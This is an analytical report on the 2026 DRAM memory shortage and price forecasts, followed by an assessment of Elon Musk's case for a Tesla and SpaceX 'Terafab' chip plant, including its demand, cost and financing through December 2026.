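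The forecast makes more sense if it describes supply to particular buyers. Suppose a chipmaker sells 50 of every 100 chips to server customers and 10 to module makers, which assemble chips into memory sticks. If it moves four chips from the module makers to the server customers, the module makers lose 40% of their supply, although the chipmaker still sells 100 chips. Han (2026) reports in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that in September Gerry Chen, who runs the module maker Team Group, described notices that module makers had recently received.

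TrendForce reported in March that DRAM makers had reallocated chips in this way, cutting shipments to PC makers and module makers while favouring servers. PC makers that received too little had to buy the rest at higher prices. By July the shortage had spread to the older chips used in televisions and set-top boxes, and TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that their prices would rise much faster than those of server chips.

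Withholding would mean that makers produced less than they could, or kept finished chips in stock, to raise the price. The evidence for this is weaker. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) mentions "disciplined production cuts" in memory for consumer electronics, but the leading makers were leaving that market and had more profitable uses for the capacity. IDC (2026) blamed the shortage partly on "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that makers put advanced processes and profit ahead of growth in volume. A company that builds fabs slowly also limits supply, but it isn't holding back finished chips.

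Efforts to raise output suggest that DRAM makers are not withholding chips. In July TrendForce described them getting more from existing fabs, moving faster to finer processes and switching production lines between products less often, to produce as many bits as possible. The reason a small buyer's order was cut affects how long the shortage may last, because withheld chips could return to the market within weeks, whereas a maker that has committed its production to servers needs months to supply anyone else.

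### Slower increases in 2027

On 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would keep rising through 2027, but more and more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the estimates. The last column shows the price calculated from the midpoint of each range, starting from 100 at the end of 2025.

| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price level (Q4 2025 = 100) |
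|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10 to 15% | 401 |
| Q1 2027 | 5 to 10% | 432 |
| Q2 2027 | 3 to 8% | 455 |
| Q3 2027 | 0 to 5% | 467 |
| Q4 2027 | 0 to 5% | 478 |

The four increases for 2027 compound to between 8% (1.05 × 1.03) and 31% (1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05). On this forecast, memory is most expensive at the end of 2027, though headlines about slowing price increases can give the impression that it is getting cheaper.

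Buyers will see an increase of more than 31%, because most of the rise in 2026 came after the year had begun. At the midpoint of each range, the average price level is 315 in 2026 and 458 in 2027, so a company that buys the same amount every quarter would pay about 45% more in 2027. Even if prices stopped rising in December 2026, it would pay 27% more.

Counterpoint expects prices to rise by smaller amounts through the first quarter of 2027 and to stabilise around the middle of the year. This is consistent with the low end of TrendForce's range for the second half, which is zero. Neither firm forecasts a fall in 2027. Counterpoint had already ruled one out in March, as the title of PC Gamer's *There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half* indicates. On 3 December, 이 (2026) reported in *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'* a forecast that prices would stop rising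 in the second half of 2027 and could fall in 2028.

Forecasts during this boom have mostly been too low. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected DRAM revenue of $618.7 billion in 2026 and $903.3 billion in 2027. But revenue was about $444 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so even if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be $637 billion. Forecasters often underestimate revenue while prices are climbing, but that is no reason to expect the next error to be in the same direction, since the same forecasters can easily be too late in predicting a fall.

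### The argument that this boom is different

Some analysts believe memory has permanently become a scarcer and more profitable product. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that DRAM makers' long-run margins will settle above those of earlier cycles. The argument depends on AI demand continuing to grow, long-term agreements steadying the market, and new fabs opening slowly.

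There is good evidence that demand will grow in 2027. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that server shipments will grow faster than the 17% it recorded for 2026. Each AI system also needs more conventional DRAM than before. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, give more work to general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use this type of memory. TechInsights describes a shift from one CPU for every four AI processors towards one for each. Robots could add further demand late in the decade, but TechInsights leaves them out of its forecast, and nobody has good evidence yet about how many robots people will buy.

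Long-term agreements are a weaker support. Several American cloud companies signed multi-year contracts, and some of those signed since the spring include price ceilings. Evertiq reported from TrendForce's figures that by the fourth quarter, ceilings covered nearly half of the volume customers bought. Because a ceiling only protects buyers from price increases, it does not help makers when prices fall.

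Makers have looked for other protection. 이 describes Samsung's agreements as relying on advance payments and SK Hynix's as reflecting the market price. An advance payment discourages a customer from leaving only if the customer would lose more by forfeiting it than it would save by leaving. Suppose a customer has paid $500 in advance and promised to buy 100 chips a quarter at $20 each. If the market price falls to $10, leaving the contract saves $1,000 in the first quarter, twice what the customer would forfeit. Samsung could insist on the contract, but it would risk alienating one of its largest customers when it needed orders. A customer whose price follows the market has no such reason to leave, but SK Hynix's revenue falls with the market. The agreements can therefore steady makers' sales volumes better than they can hold up prices.

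박 (2026), in *범용D램 공급난 내년 지속… 삼전닉스 가격협상력 커진다*, points out that agreements guaranteeing sales help makers plan by making production and investment more predictable. That could prevent a glut if makers build only for orders they trust, or cause one if the agreements make them confident enough to build too much.

The agreements make the shortage worse for everyone who lacks one. In *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026), TrendForce expected server memory price increases from the third quarter to fall mainly on customers without agreements, and on extra orders from those who had them. For example, if half the market by value is capped at no increase and the average rises 12.5%, the other half pays 25% more. The published average therefore understates the increase a small manufacturer faces. Large device makers have reason to sign too, and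 in November EconoTimes relayed a Korean newspaper report that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM agreement starting in 2027.

### New fabs

The best-supported part of the argument is that new fabs will be slow to open, but that only delays the end of the shortage. The table lists the existing makers' main projects as of early 2026, mostly from IEEE Spectrum's article and Micron's remarks to investors. Some of the dates will have changed since.

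| Maker | Site | Planned first output |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Boise, Idaho | Mid-2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan (an existing fab bought from PSMC) | Second half of 2027 |
| Micron | Near Syracuse, New York | About 2030 |
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, South Korea | 2027 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |

Micron in Singapore and SK Hynix in Indiana are also building plants to package HBM. The plants will stack chips made elsewhere, so they will not increase the number of DRAM wafers produced.

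A new fab takes a long time to go from first output to full production, because the maker has to install machines, raise the yield and then wait months for each wafer to pass through the factory. TrendForce therefore expects new fabs to add little output before the second half of 2027 and a substantial amount only in 2028. Counterpoint also gives 2028 for the main new fabs.

DRAM makers were slow to commit money. In *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025), TrendForce forecast that investment in DRAM would grow from $53.7 billion in 2025 to $61.3 billion in 2026. On those figures, makers would invest less than 10% of their 2026 revenue, down from about 35% in 2025. They have since expanded their plans, but money spent in late 2026 will mostly add output in 2028 or later.

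HBM may take some of the new capacity. TrendForce predicts in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that HBM contract prices could rise by 70 to 140% in 2027. It forecasts $3 to $5.50 a gigabit for HBM4, while Counterpoint put the average for all DRAM at $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026. HBM needs at least three times as many wafers for the same number of bits, so HBM4 at $5.50 brings in no more revenue per wafer than ordinary memory at about $1.83. Makers who look only at revenue would have little reason to move more wafers to HBM, even at the top of TrendForce's range. They may do so anyway, to keep Nvidia as a customer or because they expect conventional prices to fall.

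### The argument that it will end in a glut

Every earlier DRAM boom ended with falling prices, even though many people had good reasons at the time to expect it to last. The small size of the present gap gives some reason to doubt that this boom will last. In July TrendForce estimated that supply was only 1 to 2% short of demand in 2026, although it expected the gap to widen in 2027. A small surplus would push prices down quickly, because of the same insensitivity to price that let a small shortage push them up so far.

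Part of today's demand is for stockpiles. A shortage of CPUs slowed server assembly in the second quarter of 2026, so American cloud companies accumulated DRAM they could not yet use. They kept buying because TrendForce expected the supply of server memory modules to grow by only 15 to 20% in 2027, more slowly than CPU shipments. PC makers were also buying ahead. If a customer uses 100 chips a quarter and buys 110 to build up its stock, its orders fall by 9% when it stops stockpiling, even if it still uses 100. They fall further if it then runs the stock down, as Qualcomm's customers did with processors. Duplicate orders placed with several makers would disappear at about the same time.

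Consumer demand has already weakened. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) describes phone makers accepting almost any price in the first half of the year and then bargaining hard in the third quarter, when phone memory prices were forecast to rise 8 to 13%. Weak phone sales have not lowered prices because memory makers can move the capacity to servers. Prices would fall only if server demand stopped absorbing that capacity.

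New Chinese supply could have a larger effect by 2028. EconoTimes reported in November that most of the capacity in China's planned fab expansion should become available within two years. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue fell from 10% to 9% in the third quarter, but it can lose revenue share while making more chips, because its rivals sell more expensive memory. CXMT can also affect phone and PC memory prices without selling to American cloud companies, since a Chinese phone maker that buys from CXMT leaves more of Samsung's output for other buyers.

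The shortage of NAND flash may ease before that of DRAM. TrendForce expects new capacity and weak consumer demand to loosen NAND supply in the second half of 2027, even though AI companies are buying large amounts of it. DRAM differs because HBM uses so many wafers, but the forecast suggests that strong AI demand alone is not enough to keep a memory market short.

### Memory in the cloud companies' budgets

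The largest uncertainty is whether cloud companies will keep paying. TrendForce estimated in August that DRAM and NAND flash would take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected the total to rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, the forecast works out as follows:

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
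| Total capital spending | $198 | $297 | +50% |
| Memory | $93 | $202 | +117% |
| Everything else | $105 | $95 | −9% |

These companies would spend more than twice as much on memory, but the amount they get would grow far less. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% in 2027. If the companies' purchases grow at that rate, the price per bit would have to rise by about 71% to account for the rest of the increase (2.17 ÷ 1.27 = 1.71). The calculation is rough because the spending includes NAND flash, but higher prices clearly account for most of the increase. The 68% is therefore poor evidence that AI systems need so much more memory.

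Spending on everything else also seems unlikely to fall by 9%, because it would have to cover processors, buildings and power equipment for a larger number of servers. TrendForce itself expects the companies either to raise their budgets again or to use less memory in each system. They have already begun replacing some 96 and 128 gigabyte modules with 32 and 64 gigabyte ones. TrendForce also suggests that they could put less HBM beside future AI chips, or build chips for a single AI model.

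Like phone makers, cloud companies become more sensitive to the price of memory as its share of their costs grows. When memory is 68% of the budget, a further 10% rise in its price makes each system 6.8% more expensive, so a company with a fixed budget has to buy about 6% fewer systems.

The cloud companies' budgets have so far grown whenever memory became more expensive. But some cloud companies reported negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning that they spent more than their operations brought in. They can borrow for a while if investors believe that AI will earn enough to repay the debt. If the cloud companies cut back, memory demand would fall quickly, because they can reduce uncommitted orders from one quarter to the next. HBM and server modules take 51% of the DRAM bits made in 2026, so a 10% cut in those orders would remove about 5% of total demand, more than the shortfall that TrendForce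 estimated for the year. New fabs would not have a comparable effect until 2028.

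## Elon Musk's argument that Tesla must build a fab

Most of the companies in Bloomberg's report were worried about 2026, but Elon Musk was looking further ahead. On Tesla's results call of 28 January 2026, he told investors that chip supply would probably limit the company's growth "in three or four years", meaning 2029 or 2030, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). He argued that even the maximum output of Samsung, TSMC and Micron would not be enough, so Tesla would have to build a "Terafab", a very large plant in the United States for logic chips, memory and packaging.

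Musk also wanted protection against geopolitical risk. He named no country, but TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims. If shipments stopped, Tesla could still fit steering wheels and pedals to its self-driving cars, but Optimus, the humanoid robot it is developing, would be useless without an AI chip.

Musk had first raised the idea at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 6 November 2025. He said Tesla would probably have to build "a gigantic chip fab" and might work with Intel, as Ghosh (2025) reported in *Musk plans Tesla mega AI chip fab, mulls potential Intel partnership*. I-Connect007's *Tesla Weighs Building ‘Gigantic’ Chip Fab to Meet AI Demand* (2025) quotes him saying that suppliers' best case was "still not enough". He had in mind 100,000 wafers a month at first and ten times as many later, according to Ticong (2025) in *Elon Musk Floats ‘Terafab’ as Tesla’s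 Next Big AI Chip Bet*.

### Where Bloomberg's account is too narrow

Mochizuki called the project a "memory fabrication plant" and presented it as a response to the current shortage. But Musk had described a plant for several kinds of chip, and Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026), published within hours of the call, quoted him correctly.

Musk's best-known line, that Tesla must "hit the chip wall or make a fab", comes from an episode of Peter Diamandis's podcast dated 6 January, according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2026). Mochizuki dated it to late January, but it isn't in the transcript of the call. Musk was discussing TSMC and AI processors when he said it, and earlier in the episode he had bet that Tesla would have a "2 nanometer fab", a plant for the most advanced logic chips. Bloomberg therefore used a remark mainly about processors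 to illustrate a memory shortage.

Musk was forecasting a future shortage, and by his own account the current one was not holding Tesla back. When Dan Levy of Barclays asked on the January call whether Tesla had any trouble getting memory in the near term, Musk replied that Tesla's AI software used memory very efficiently and that the company had "a solution for logic and memory" for roughly the next three years.

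Bloomberg had some reason to emphasise memory. Musk told investors that it might be "an even bigger limiter" than logic. Tesla had supply deals with TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas, but no advanced memory fab was operating at scale in the United States. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Musk called memory his biggest concern and mentioned the soaring price of DDR memory.

### How the shortage affected Tesla in 2026

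Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in January that battery packs were the company's biggest constraint worldwide. Its results for the following months show little sign of a memory problem. Tesla delivered more cars than in any previous second quarter, and its revenue rose 26% to $28.2 billion, according to Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Profitability was worse than analysts expected, which Sapariya (2026) attributed in *Tesla postQ* to pricing, the mix of products, and spending on AI, robotics and factories. Tesla also more than doubled its computing power in Texas in the first half of the year, EVWire reported, so it could still get AI servers and the memory in them.

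Tesla probably paid more for memory, but the increase would be hard to see in its results. If the DRAM in each car cost $150 more and Tesla sold half a million cars in a quarter, the extra cost would be $75 million, or about 0.3% of revenue. Tesla was most likely in the same position as Ford, whose finance chief, Sherry House, said in February that the company had enough memory but was seeing "pressure on pricing", according to Jalopnik's *AI Data Center Demand May Cause A New Chip Shortage*.

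The shortage of early 2026 is therefore weak evidence for a Tesla fab. Musk's case depends on what happens later, and it needs four premises:

1. Tesla's cars, robots and computing will need more chips than its suppliers plan to make.
2. The suppliers will not expand enough to close the gap.
3. Tesla cannot secure the chips by contract, prepayment or part-ownership of a supplier's fab.
4. Tesla can build a fab in time and at a cost it can bear.

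### How many chips Tesla needs

Musk's own figures for how many chips he wants differ widely. According to Tom's Hardware, he told the investor Ron Baron that he wanted 100 to 200 billion AI chips a year. In February he told Patel that he wanted enough chips to use 100 gigawatts of power by 2030. At a kilowatt each, that is 100 million chips, a thousandth of the lower figure he gave Baron.

The table converts these figures, and two others, into wafers of logic chips. It assumes two AI chips per car or robot and 50 working chips per wafer, a yield that is roughly right for the largest chips a fab can make. Smaller chips would need fewer wafers.

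| Demand in a year | AI chips | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million robots and 2 million cars | 6 million | 10,000 |
| Every new car in the world (about 90 million) | 180 million | 300,000 |
| 100 gigawatts of computing | 100 million | 167,000 |
| Musk's figure to Baron, lower end | 100 billion | 167 million |

The figure in the last row can't be a serious plan. Even if each chip used only 100 watts, 100 billion of them would need 10 terawatts, about 20 times the average electricity use of the United States. Musk may have misspoken or been counting much smaller chips.

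At the volumes in the first row, Tesla's cars and robots would need only a tenth of the capacity of the first 100,000-wafer fab. Those volumes include a million robots a year, the full target for the production line Tesla is planning in Fremont, California. Tesla was very far from making that many. Musk said in January that Optimus was still in research and development, and that he expected no significant production until about the end of 2026. He named the robot's hand, its AI and mass production as the three hardest problems. If any of them takes longer to solve than he hopes, Tesla will need fewer chips and will need them later.

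Tesla's robotaxi fleet was also growing more slowly than Musk had forecast. In January he said well over 500 robotaxis were carrying paying customers, and he thought the number would "double every month". At that rate there would have been about 32,000 by July. Most of the 500 had a safety monitor on board. By July, Tesla's robotaxis had driven just over 380,000 miles without a monitor, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026). Musk expects a robotaxi to work at least 50 hours a week, which is 1,000 miles at an assumed 20 miles an hour. About 15 cars could have driven those 380,000 miles in six months.

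These numbers could rise quickly, and a fab has to be ready before the demand arrives. EVWire reported that the pay award shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes targets of a million robots and a million robotaxis over ten years. Meeting those targets would still not use all of a Terafab's capacity.

The demand to fill a fab would come from Musk's plan for data centres in space, which involves launching satellites carrying 100 gigawatts of AI computing every year. Patel put all the AI computing in the world at 20 to 25 gigawatts and calculated that the plan would take about 10,000 rocket launches a year, or more than one an hour. The rockets belong to SpaceX, Musk's space company. By March, the plan was for SpaceX and Tesla to run Terafab jointly, according to Fortune (2026). Musk has a plausible case that his companies together will run out of chips if the space plan works,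 but a much weaker case that Tesla alone will.

### Why memory could be the tighter limit

Whether Musk was right about memory depends on the same distinction. In the third quarter of 2026, the world was producing DRAM at a rate of about 51 billion gigabytes a year, judging by TrendForce's revenue figures and Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 a gigabit. If each of the 3 million cars and robots in the table had 128 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a flagship phone, Tesla would need 384 million gigabytes, or less than 1% of world output. Tesla would only have to outbid other buyers for that small share, as carmakers usually can, and the memory industry wouldn't need to grow to supply it.

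If each of the 100 million data-centre chips had 190 gigabytes of HBM, about as much as Nvidia's Blackwell, they would need 19 billion gigabytes in total, or 37% of all the DRAM now made. At Micron's trade ratio of three to one, this would use roughly as many wafers as the entire DRAM industry does today. The logic chips would take 167,000 wafers a month, enough to fill one very large fab. Musk is therefore right that memory is the tighter limit for the space plan. TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) found in May that the memory side of the project "remains wide open".

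### Whether suppliers will expand enough

Musk and his suppliers largely agree about how long a fab takes. He told Patel that, by TSMC's and Samsung's estimates, a new fab needs five years from the start of the project to reach high-volume production at a good yield. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on its first-quarter 2026 call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with no shortcuts, according to Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist*. Musk answered that there would be no Terafab if TSMC could keep up with his demand. Wccftech reported that he has also said the suppliers are "moving like lightning" by their own standards but would still limit Tesla's output.

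The memory makers' cautious investment in 2026 supports his argument. As Musk told Patel, people who have worked in the memory business for decades have seen boom and bust ten times.

New memory fabs are due to reach substantial output in 2028, before the period that worries Musk. For memory to limit Tesla in 2029 or 2030, demand would have to outgrow the supply from those fabs as well. That could happen if AI spending keeps rising as fast as it has, but the 2026 shortage is weak evidence that it will.

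On Diamandis's podcast, Musk called TSMC's fear of building too much capacity valid, because chip output could grow faster than the electricity supply needed to run the chips. He expected large data centres to have more chips than they could power by about the end of 2026. If he was right, data-centre companies would eventually order fewer chips, leaving more factory capacity for Tesla. Cars and robots would avoid this problem because they can charge at night, when the grid has spare power. Musk proposes putting data centres in space, where solar panels can power them, so this part of his argument also depends on the rockets.

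### Whether contracts could secure the chips

Tesla already has a $16.5 billion agreement, made in July 2025, for Samsung to make AI6, a future Tesla chip, according to IT Brief New Zealand. TSMC and Samsung will both make its predecessor, AI5, at plants in Taiwan, South Korea, Arizona and Texas. Assuming a finished wafer costs $20,000 and holds 50 chips, $16.5 billion would buy 825,000 wafers, or about 41 million chips. That would be enough for 20 million cars or robots with two chips each, ten times the combined million robots and million robotaxis in Musk's pay award. The Samsung deal covers only logic chips, so Tesla would need similar agreements for memory.

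Patel asked why Tesla didn't pay TSMC in advance to build more fabs. "I've already told them that," Musk replied. He said he had also offered to guarantee to buy the output of new fabs from TSMC, Samsung and Micron, but that the companies were already building as fast as they could.

The argument for building a fab depends heavily on why these offers failed. If the suppliers have reached a physical limit, such as too few chip-making machines or experienced engineers, Tesla would run into the same limit, because it would have to hire from the same pool of people and, as Musk acknowledged, buy from the same handful of toolmakers. If the suppliers instead doubt that Tesla will want so many chips, a larger advance payment should persuade them, and would probably cost Tesla less than building a fab.

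Suppose a supplier builds a $15 billion fab for Tesla, and Tesla pays $5 billion in advance. If Tesla's robots failed, the supplier would have $10 billion at risk and would need to find other customers. If Tesla paid $12 billion in advance, the supplier would risk only $3 billion. Tesla would still have an experienced company running the plant, but it would lose most of the $12 billion if it never needed the chips. If Tesla built the fab itself, it would risk the full $15 billion, and the plant might not work.

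Musk can reply that the suppliers are slow out of habit and that Tesla would build faster with the same machines. This is his main disagreement with Wei. If Musk is right, building a fab would give Tesla new capacity sooner than any supply contract could. Tesla has built car and battery factories and a lithium refinery, but it has no record in chipmaking against which to test the claim.

Tesla could also buy part of a supplier's fab. Sony, Denso and Toyota own minority stakes in TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes chips for cars and cameras. A stake can give the customer a claim on output while TSMC's engineers run the machines. Diamandis's co-host, Dave Blundin, suggested buying Intel for its sites, licences and machines, but Musk thought "it needs to be a new fab". He also told Patel that Tesla couldn't partner with existing fabs because their output was too low. That is a good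 reason not to share an existing fab, but it doesn't rule out owning part of a new one.

### Making chips or buying them

Economists who study whether a company should make its own inputs usually start with the risk of depending on a supplier. If a company designs its product around one supplier's part, that supplier can raise the price or favour another customer when the contract comes up for renewal. Tesla limits this risk for logic chips by buying from both TSMC and Samsung. Memory chips are more standardised, so buyers can normally switch suppliers more easily, but in 2026 none of the three big memory makers needed another customer.

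A fab of its own could help Tesla resist Micron's price increases, even if it supplied only some of the memory chips Tesla needs. But Tesla would have this leverage only once the fab could produce chips, and it would be weak during a shortage, when Micron can sell the same chips to a cloud company.

But a fab has very high fixed costs. Suppose one with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month costs $12 billion a year to own and run, however many wafers it makes. At full capacity, that is $10,000 per wafer, or $200 per chip if each wafer yields 50 chips. If Tesla's cars and robots need only 10,000 wafers a month, the cost rises to $100,000 per wafer and $2,000 per chip. TSMC can fill its plants by serving many customers whose sales rise and fall at different times. Tesla could offer its spare capacity to other companies, but they would have to trust a new manufacturer with their designs. A smaller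 plant would be cheaper but would lose some economies of scale.

Specialisation also favours buying. TSMC and Micron learn from every wafer they make and spread the cost of developing each new process over an enormous output. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Musk's plan "virtually impossible" for this reason, according to *Musk's terafab*. He said that besides building the factory, Tesla would have to master engineering and craftsmanship that TSMC had refined over decades. Nvidia is one of TSMC's largest customers and sells AI hardware to Tesla, so Huang isn't a neutral judge, but Wei made much the same point. On the January call, Musk answered such criticism by saying "Yes, I know fabs are really hard" and then listing other factories that Tesla had learned to build.

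Making memory carries an additional risk because its price falls so far in a glut. If Tesla can make a chip for $10 while the market price is $20, it saves money. If the market price falls to $5, Tesla must either keep using its own more expensive chips or leave the plant idle and still pay for it.

### What protection against a blockade is worth

The geopolitical argument is separate, because a fab could be worth having as insurance even if it never made cheap chips. Tesla earned about $5 billion of gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 (20.1% of $24.9 billion in revenue), or $20 billion a year at that rate. If losing its Asian chips would stop all production for a year, and a modest fab costs $3 billion a year ($15 billion spread over five years), the fab pays for itself as insurance only when the chance of such a loss in any given year is above 15%. Musk may think the risk is that high,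 and the stakes would grow if Optimus became a large business, though most companies would look for cheaper protection first.

A stockpile would be cheaper than a fab. If a year's supply of chips costs $3 billion and capital costs 8% a year, holding the stock costs about $240 million a year, which is worthwhile if the yearly risk of a supply interruption is above 1.2%. That estimate is too low, because Tesla hopes to replace AI5 with AI6 in under a year and old chips lose value. But even if the stock lost a third of its value every year, it would cost less than half as much as the fab.

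Tesla's supply of logic chips is also less exposed than Musk implies, since TSMC and Samsung will make some of them in Arizona and Texas. Its memory supply is more exposed, although Micron's new fab in Idaho should start production in mid-2027. A Terafab wouldn't remove the risk entirely, because it would still depend on machines and spare parts from abroad. The toolmakers Musk named to Patel included ASML, which is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese.

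### Whether Tesla could build in time and afford it

If a fab takes three to five years, as Wei said, one that Tesla started in 2026 would reach volume production between 2029 and 2031. Musk expects the shortage in 2029 or 2030, so Tesla would have to build its first fab as fast as an experienced chipmaker like TSMC. As of July, Tesla had not announced a location for the large plant, though it had ordered equipment for a development fab in Austin, according to the transcript published by AllMind. Musk told Baron that he thinks in timelines of one or two years. If Tesla can't work that fast, the fab will start production after the shortage it was meant to prevent, perhaps during a glut.

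A fab would be expensive for a company of Tesla's size. Tesla had more than $44 billion of cash and investments in January, but it planned to spend over $20 billion in 2026 on other projects, and Taneja had no figure yet for the fab. By July the forecast was over $25 billion. Capital spending reached a record $5.79 billion in the second quarter, and the shares fell 13% after the results, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences*, which cited weak earnings and low cash. Tesla's net profit that quarter was $1.11 billion. At that rate, a basic $15 billion fab would take more than three years of profit, and the 100,000-wafer plant that Musk described would take far longer. Tesla can raise money from investors and share the cost with SpaceX, so it could probably pay for one fab, though not easily if the fab stood mostly empty.

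Musk's more careful statements are easier to defend than the claim that Tesla must build a Terafab. He told investors it would be "crazy not to try", and told Patel that Tesla would start with a small fab, make its mistakes there and then build a big one. He added that "success is not guaranteed".

A small fab can be worth building even when going straight to a large one would lose money on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large fab costs $30 billion, has a 20% chance of working, and is worth $60 billion if it does. Building it straight away loses $18 billion on average. If a $2 billion trial could first reveal whether the large fab would work, Tesla would have an 80% chance of losing $2 billion and a 20% chance of gaining $28 billion, for an average gain of $4 billion. Tesla would learn less from a real trial, because a small fab can't show whether a large one will produce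 millions of chips at a good yield, but it would show fairly cheaply whether Tesla can make working chips at all.

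## The Terafab plan from January to December 2026

By December 2026, Tesla was preparing a research fab in Austin, Texas, and SpaceX was about to build a far larger plant in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, in line with Musk's plan to start with a small fab and then build a big one. People use the name Terafab for each site and for the partnership between the two companies, so a statement about "Terafab" may not be true of all three.

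| 2026 | What "Terafab" meant | Site | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A Tesla fab for logic, memory and packaging | United States, no site named | None |
| March | A joint project of Tesla and SpaceX | Austin | $20 to 25 billion |
| April | A research fab making a few thousand wafers a month | Tesla's Giga Texas factory, Austin | About $3 billion |
| May | A production site that SpaceX proposed | Grimes County | $55 billion, possibly $119 billion |
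| August | The same site, now confirmed | Grimes County | $16.8 billion for the first phase |

In July, Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the highest cost estimate had risen about sixfold in eight weeks. The newsletter doubts SpaceX's valuation, but it works closely from contracts and official filings. The $20 billion estimate was for one fab near Austin, while the $119 billion estimate is for a campus built in four phases with its own power plants, so the increase isn't a cost overrun in the usual sense.

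The research fab is the smaller project. Musk told investors in April that Tesla had finished planning it and would start construction in 2026, according to the call transcript from Tesla (2026). If it made 3,000 wafers a month with 50 working chips on each, it would produce 1.8 million chips a year, enough for 900,000 cars or robots with two chips each. Actual output would be lower because a research fab is used for experiments much of the time.

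### The production site

On 6 August the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 new jobs. The plant would have over 100 million square feet (about 9.3 square kilometres) of manufacturing space, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026).

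The floor area of 100 million square feet and the $16.8 billion cost, which news reports often give together, can't describe the same stage of the project. They would imply a cost of $168 a square foot, which is cheap for an ordinary office and far too little for a fab full of chip-making machines. The 100 million square feet is the eventual plan, according to Sina Finance's *特斯拉与SpaceX 合并预期升温，马斯克的Terafab正* (2026). Even at $119 billion, the cost would be only $1,190 a square foot, so either much of the space will be simpler than a fab or the final cost will be higher.

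The campus is also meant to include AI facilities and gas-fired power plants, and part of the cost is for those plants. It would generate its own electricity instead of drawing on the public grid.

The number of jobs also differs between documents. The governor's 3,000 is a forecast and doesn't bind SpaceX. The company's contract with the county requires 1,800 full-time jobs by the end of 2035, and transfers from Musk's other companies count towards that total. SpaceX also committed to ten jobs in each of its eight applications for school tax relief, or 80 in all, which is the legal minimum. Companies have good reason to promise only the minimum, so SpaceX may expect to hire more.

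### Money spent, promised and described

SpaceX's first estimates came from a public notice in Grimes County, which Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) covered on 6 May. The later figure of $16.8 billion covers one phase, while the $55 billion covered several, so the lower figure is not necessarily a cut.

| Amount | Purpose | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
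| $119 billion | All phases | SpaceX's estimate, if it builds them all |
| $55 billion | "Initial phases" | SpaceX's estimate |
| $16.8 billion | First phase | Plan announced by the state |
| $5 billion | Investment by the end of 2030 | Condition of the county contract |
| $20 million a year | Payments to the county instead of property tax | Owed unless SpaceX cancels |
| $10 million | Payment due by 2 August 2026 | Unconditional |

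The $5 billion is about 4% of the possible total, and $4.5 billion is enough to satisfy the contract. SpaceX can also cancel for any reason with 30 days' notice. It would then repay up to three years of the property tax it had saved, minus what it had already paid the county. That repayment is almost nothing while the site is nearly empty, so SpaceX could have abandoned the plant in the summer of 2026 for about $10 million. The repayment grows as SpaceX builds, and could reach hundreds of millions of dollars for a completed campus.

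Little of the money had gone into Grimes County by December. The schedule SpaceX filed with the state shows $40 million of taxable property there in 2026. The clearest evidence of spending on chipmaking comes from Austin, where Tesla reported progress in July on construction and equipment purchases, according to S&P Global.

SpaceX can afford the first phase. It raised $86 billion by selling shares to the public in June, and then borrowed $25 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that SpaceX had about $105 billion in cash by July, $25 billion of which it had promised to keep in reserve to support its credit rating. The first phase would take about a fifth of the remaining $80 billion.

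But SpaceX was spending about $36 billion a year more than its operations brought in, mostly because of its AI data centres. At that rate the $80 billion would last a little over two years, until about the time Musk wants the plant to start production. The later phases therefore depend on SpaceX raising more money. It did so easily in June, when it sold $25 billion of bonds and investors ordered $89 billion.

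### Who owns and leads the project

Formally, the Grimes County plant belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX is the only parent of TeraFab AI, LLC, the company that applied for state tax relief. SpaceX's finance chief signed the county contract, and SpaceX receives the state's grant. xAI, Musk's AI company, is also part of the project, but SpaceX bought it in February.

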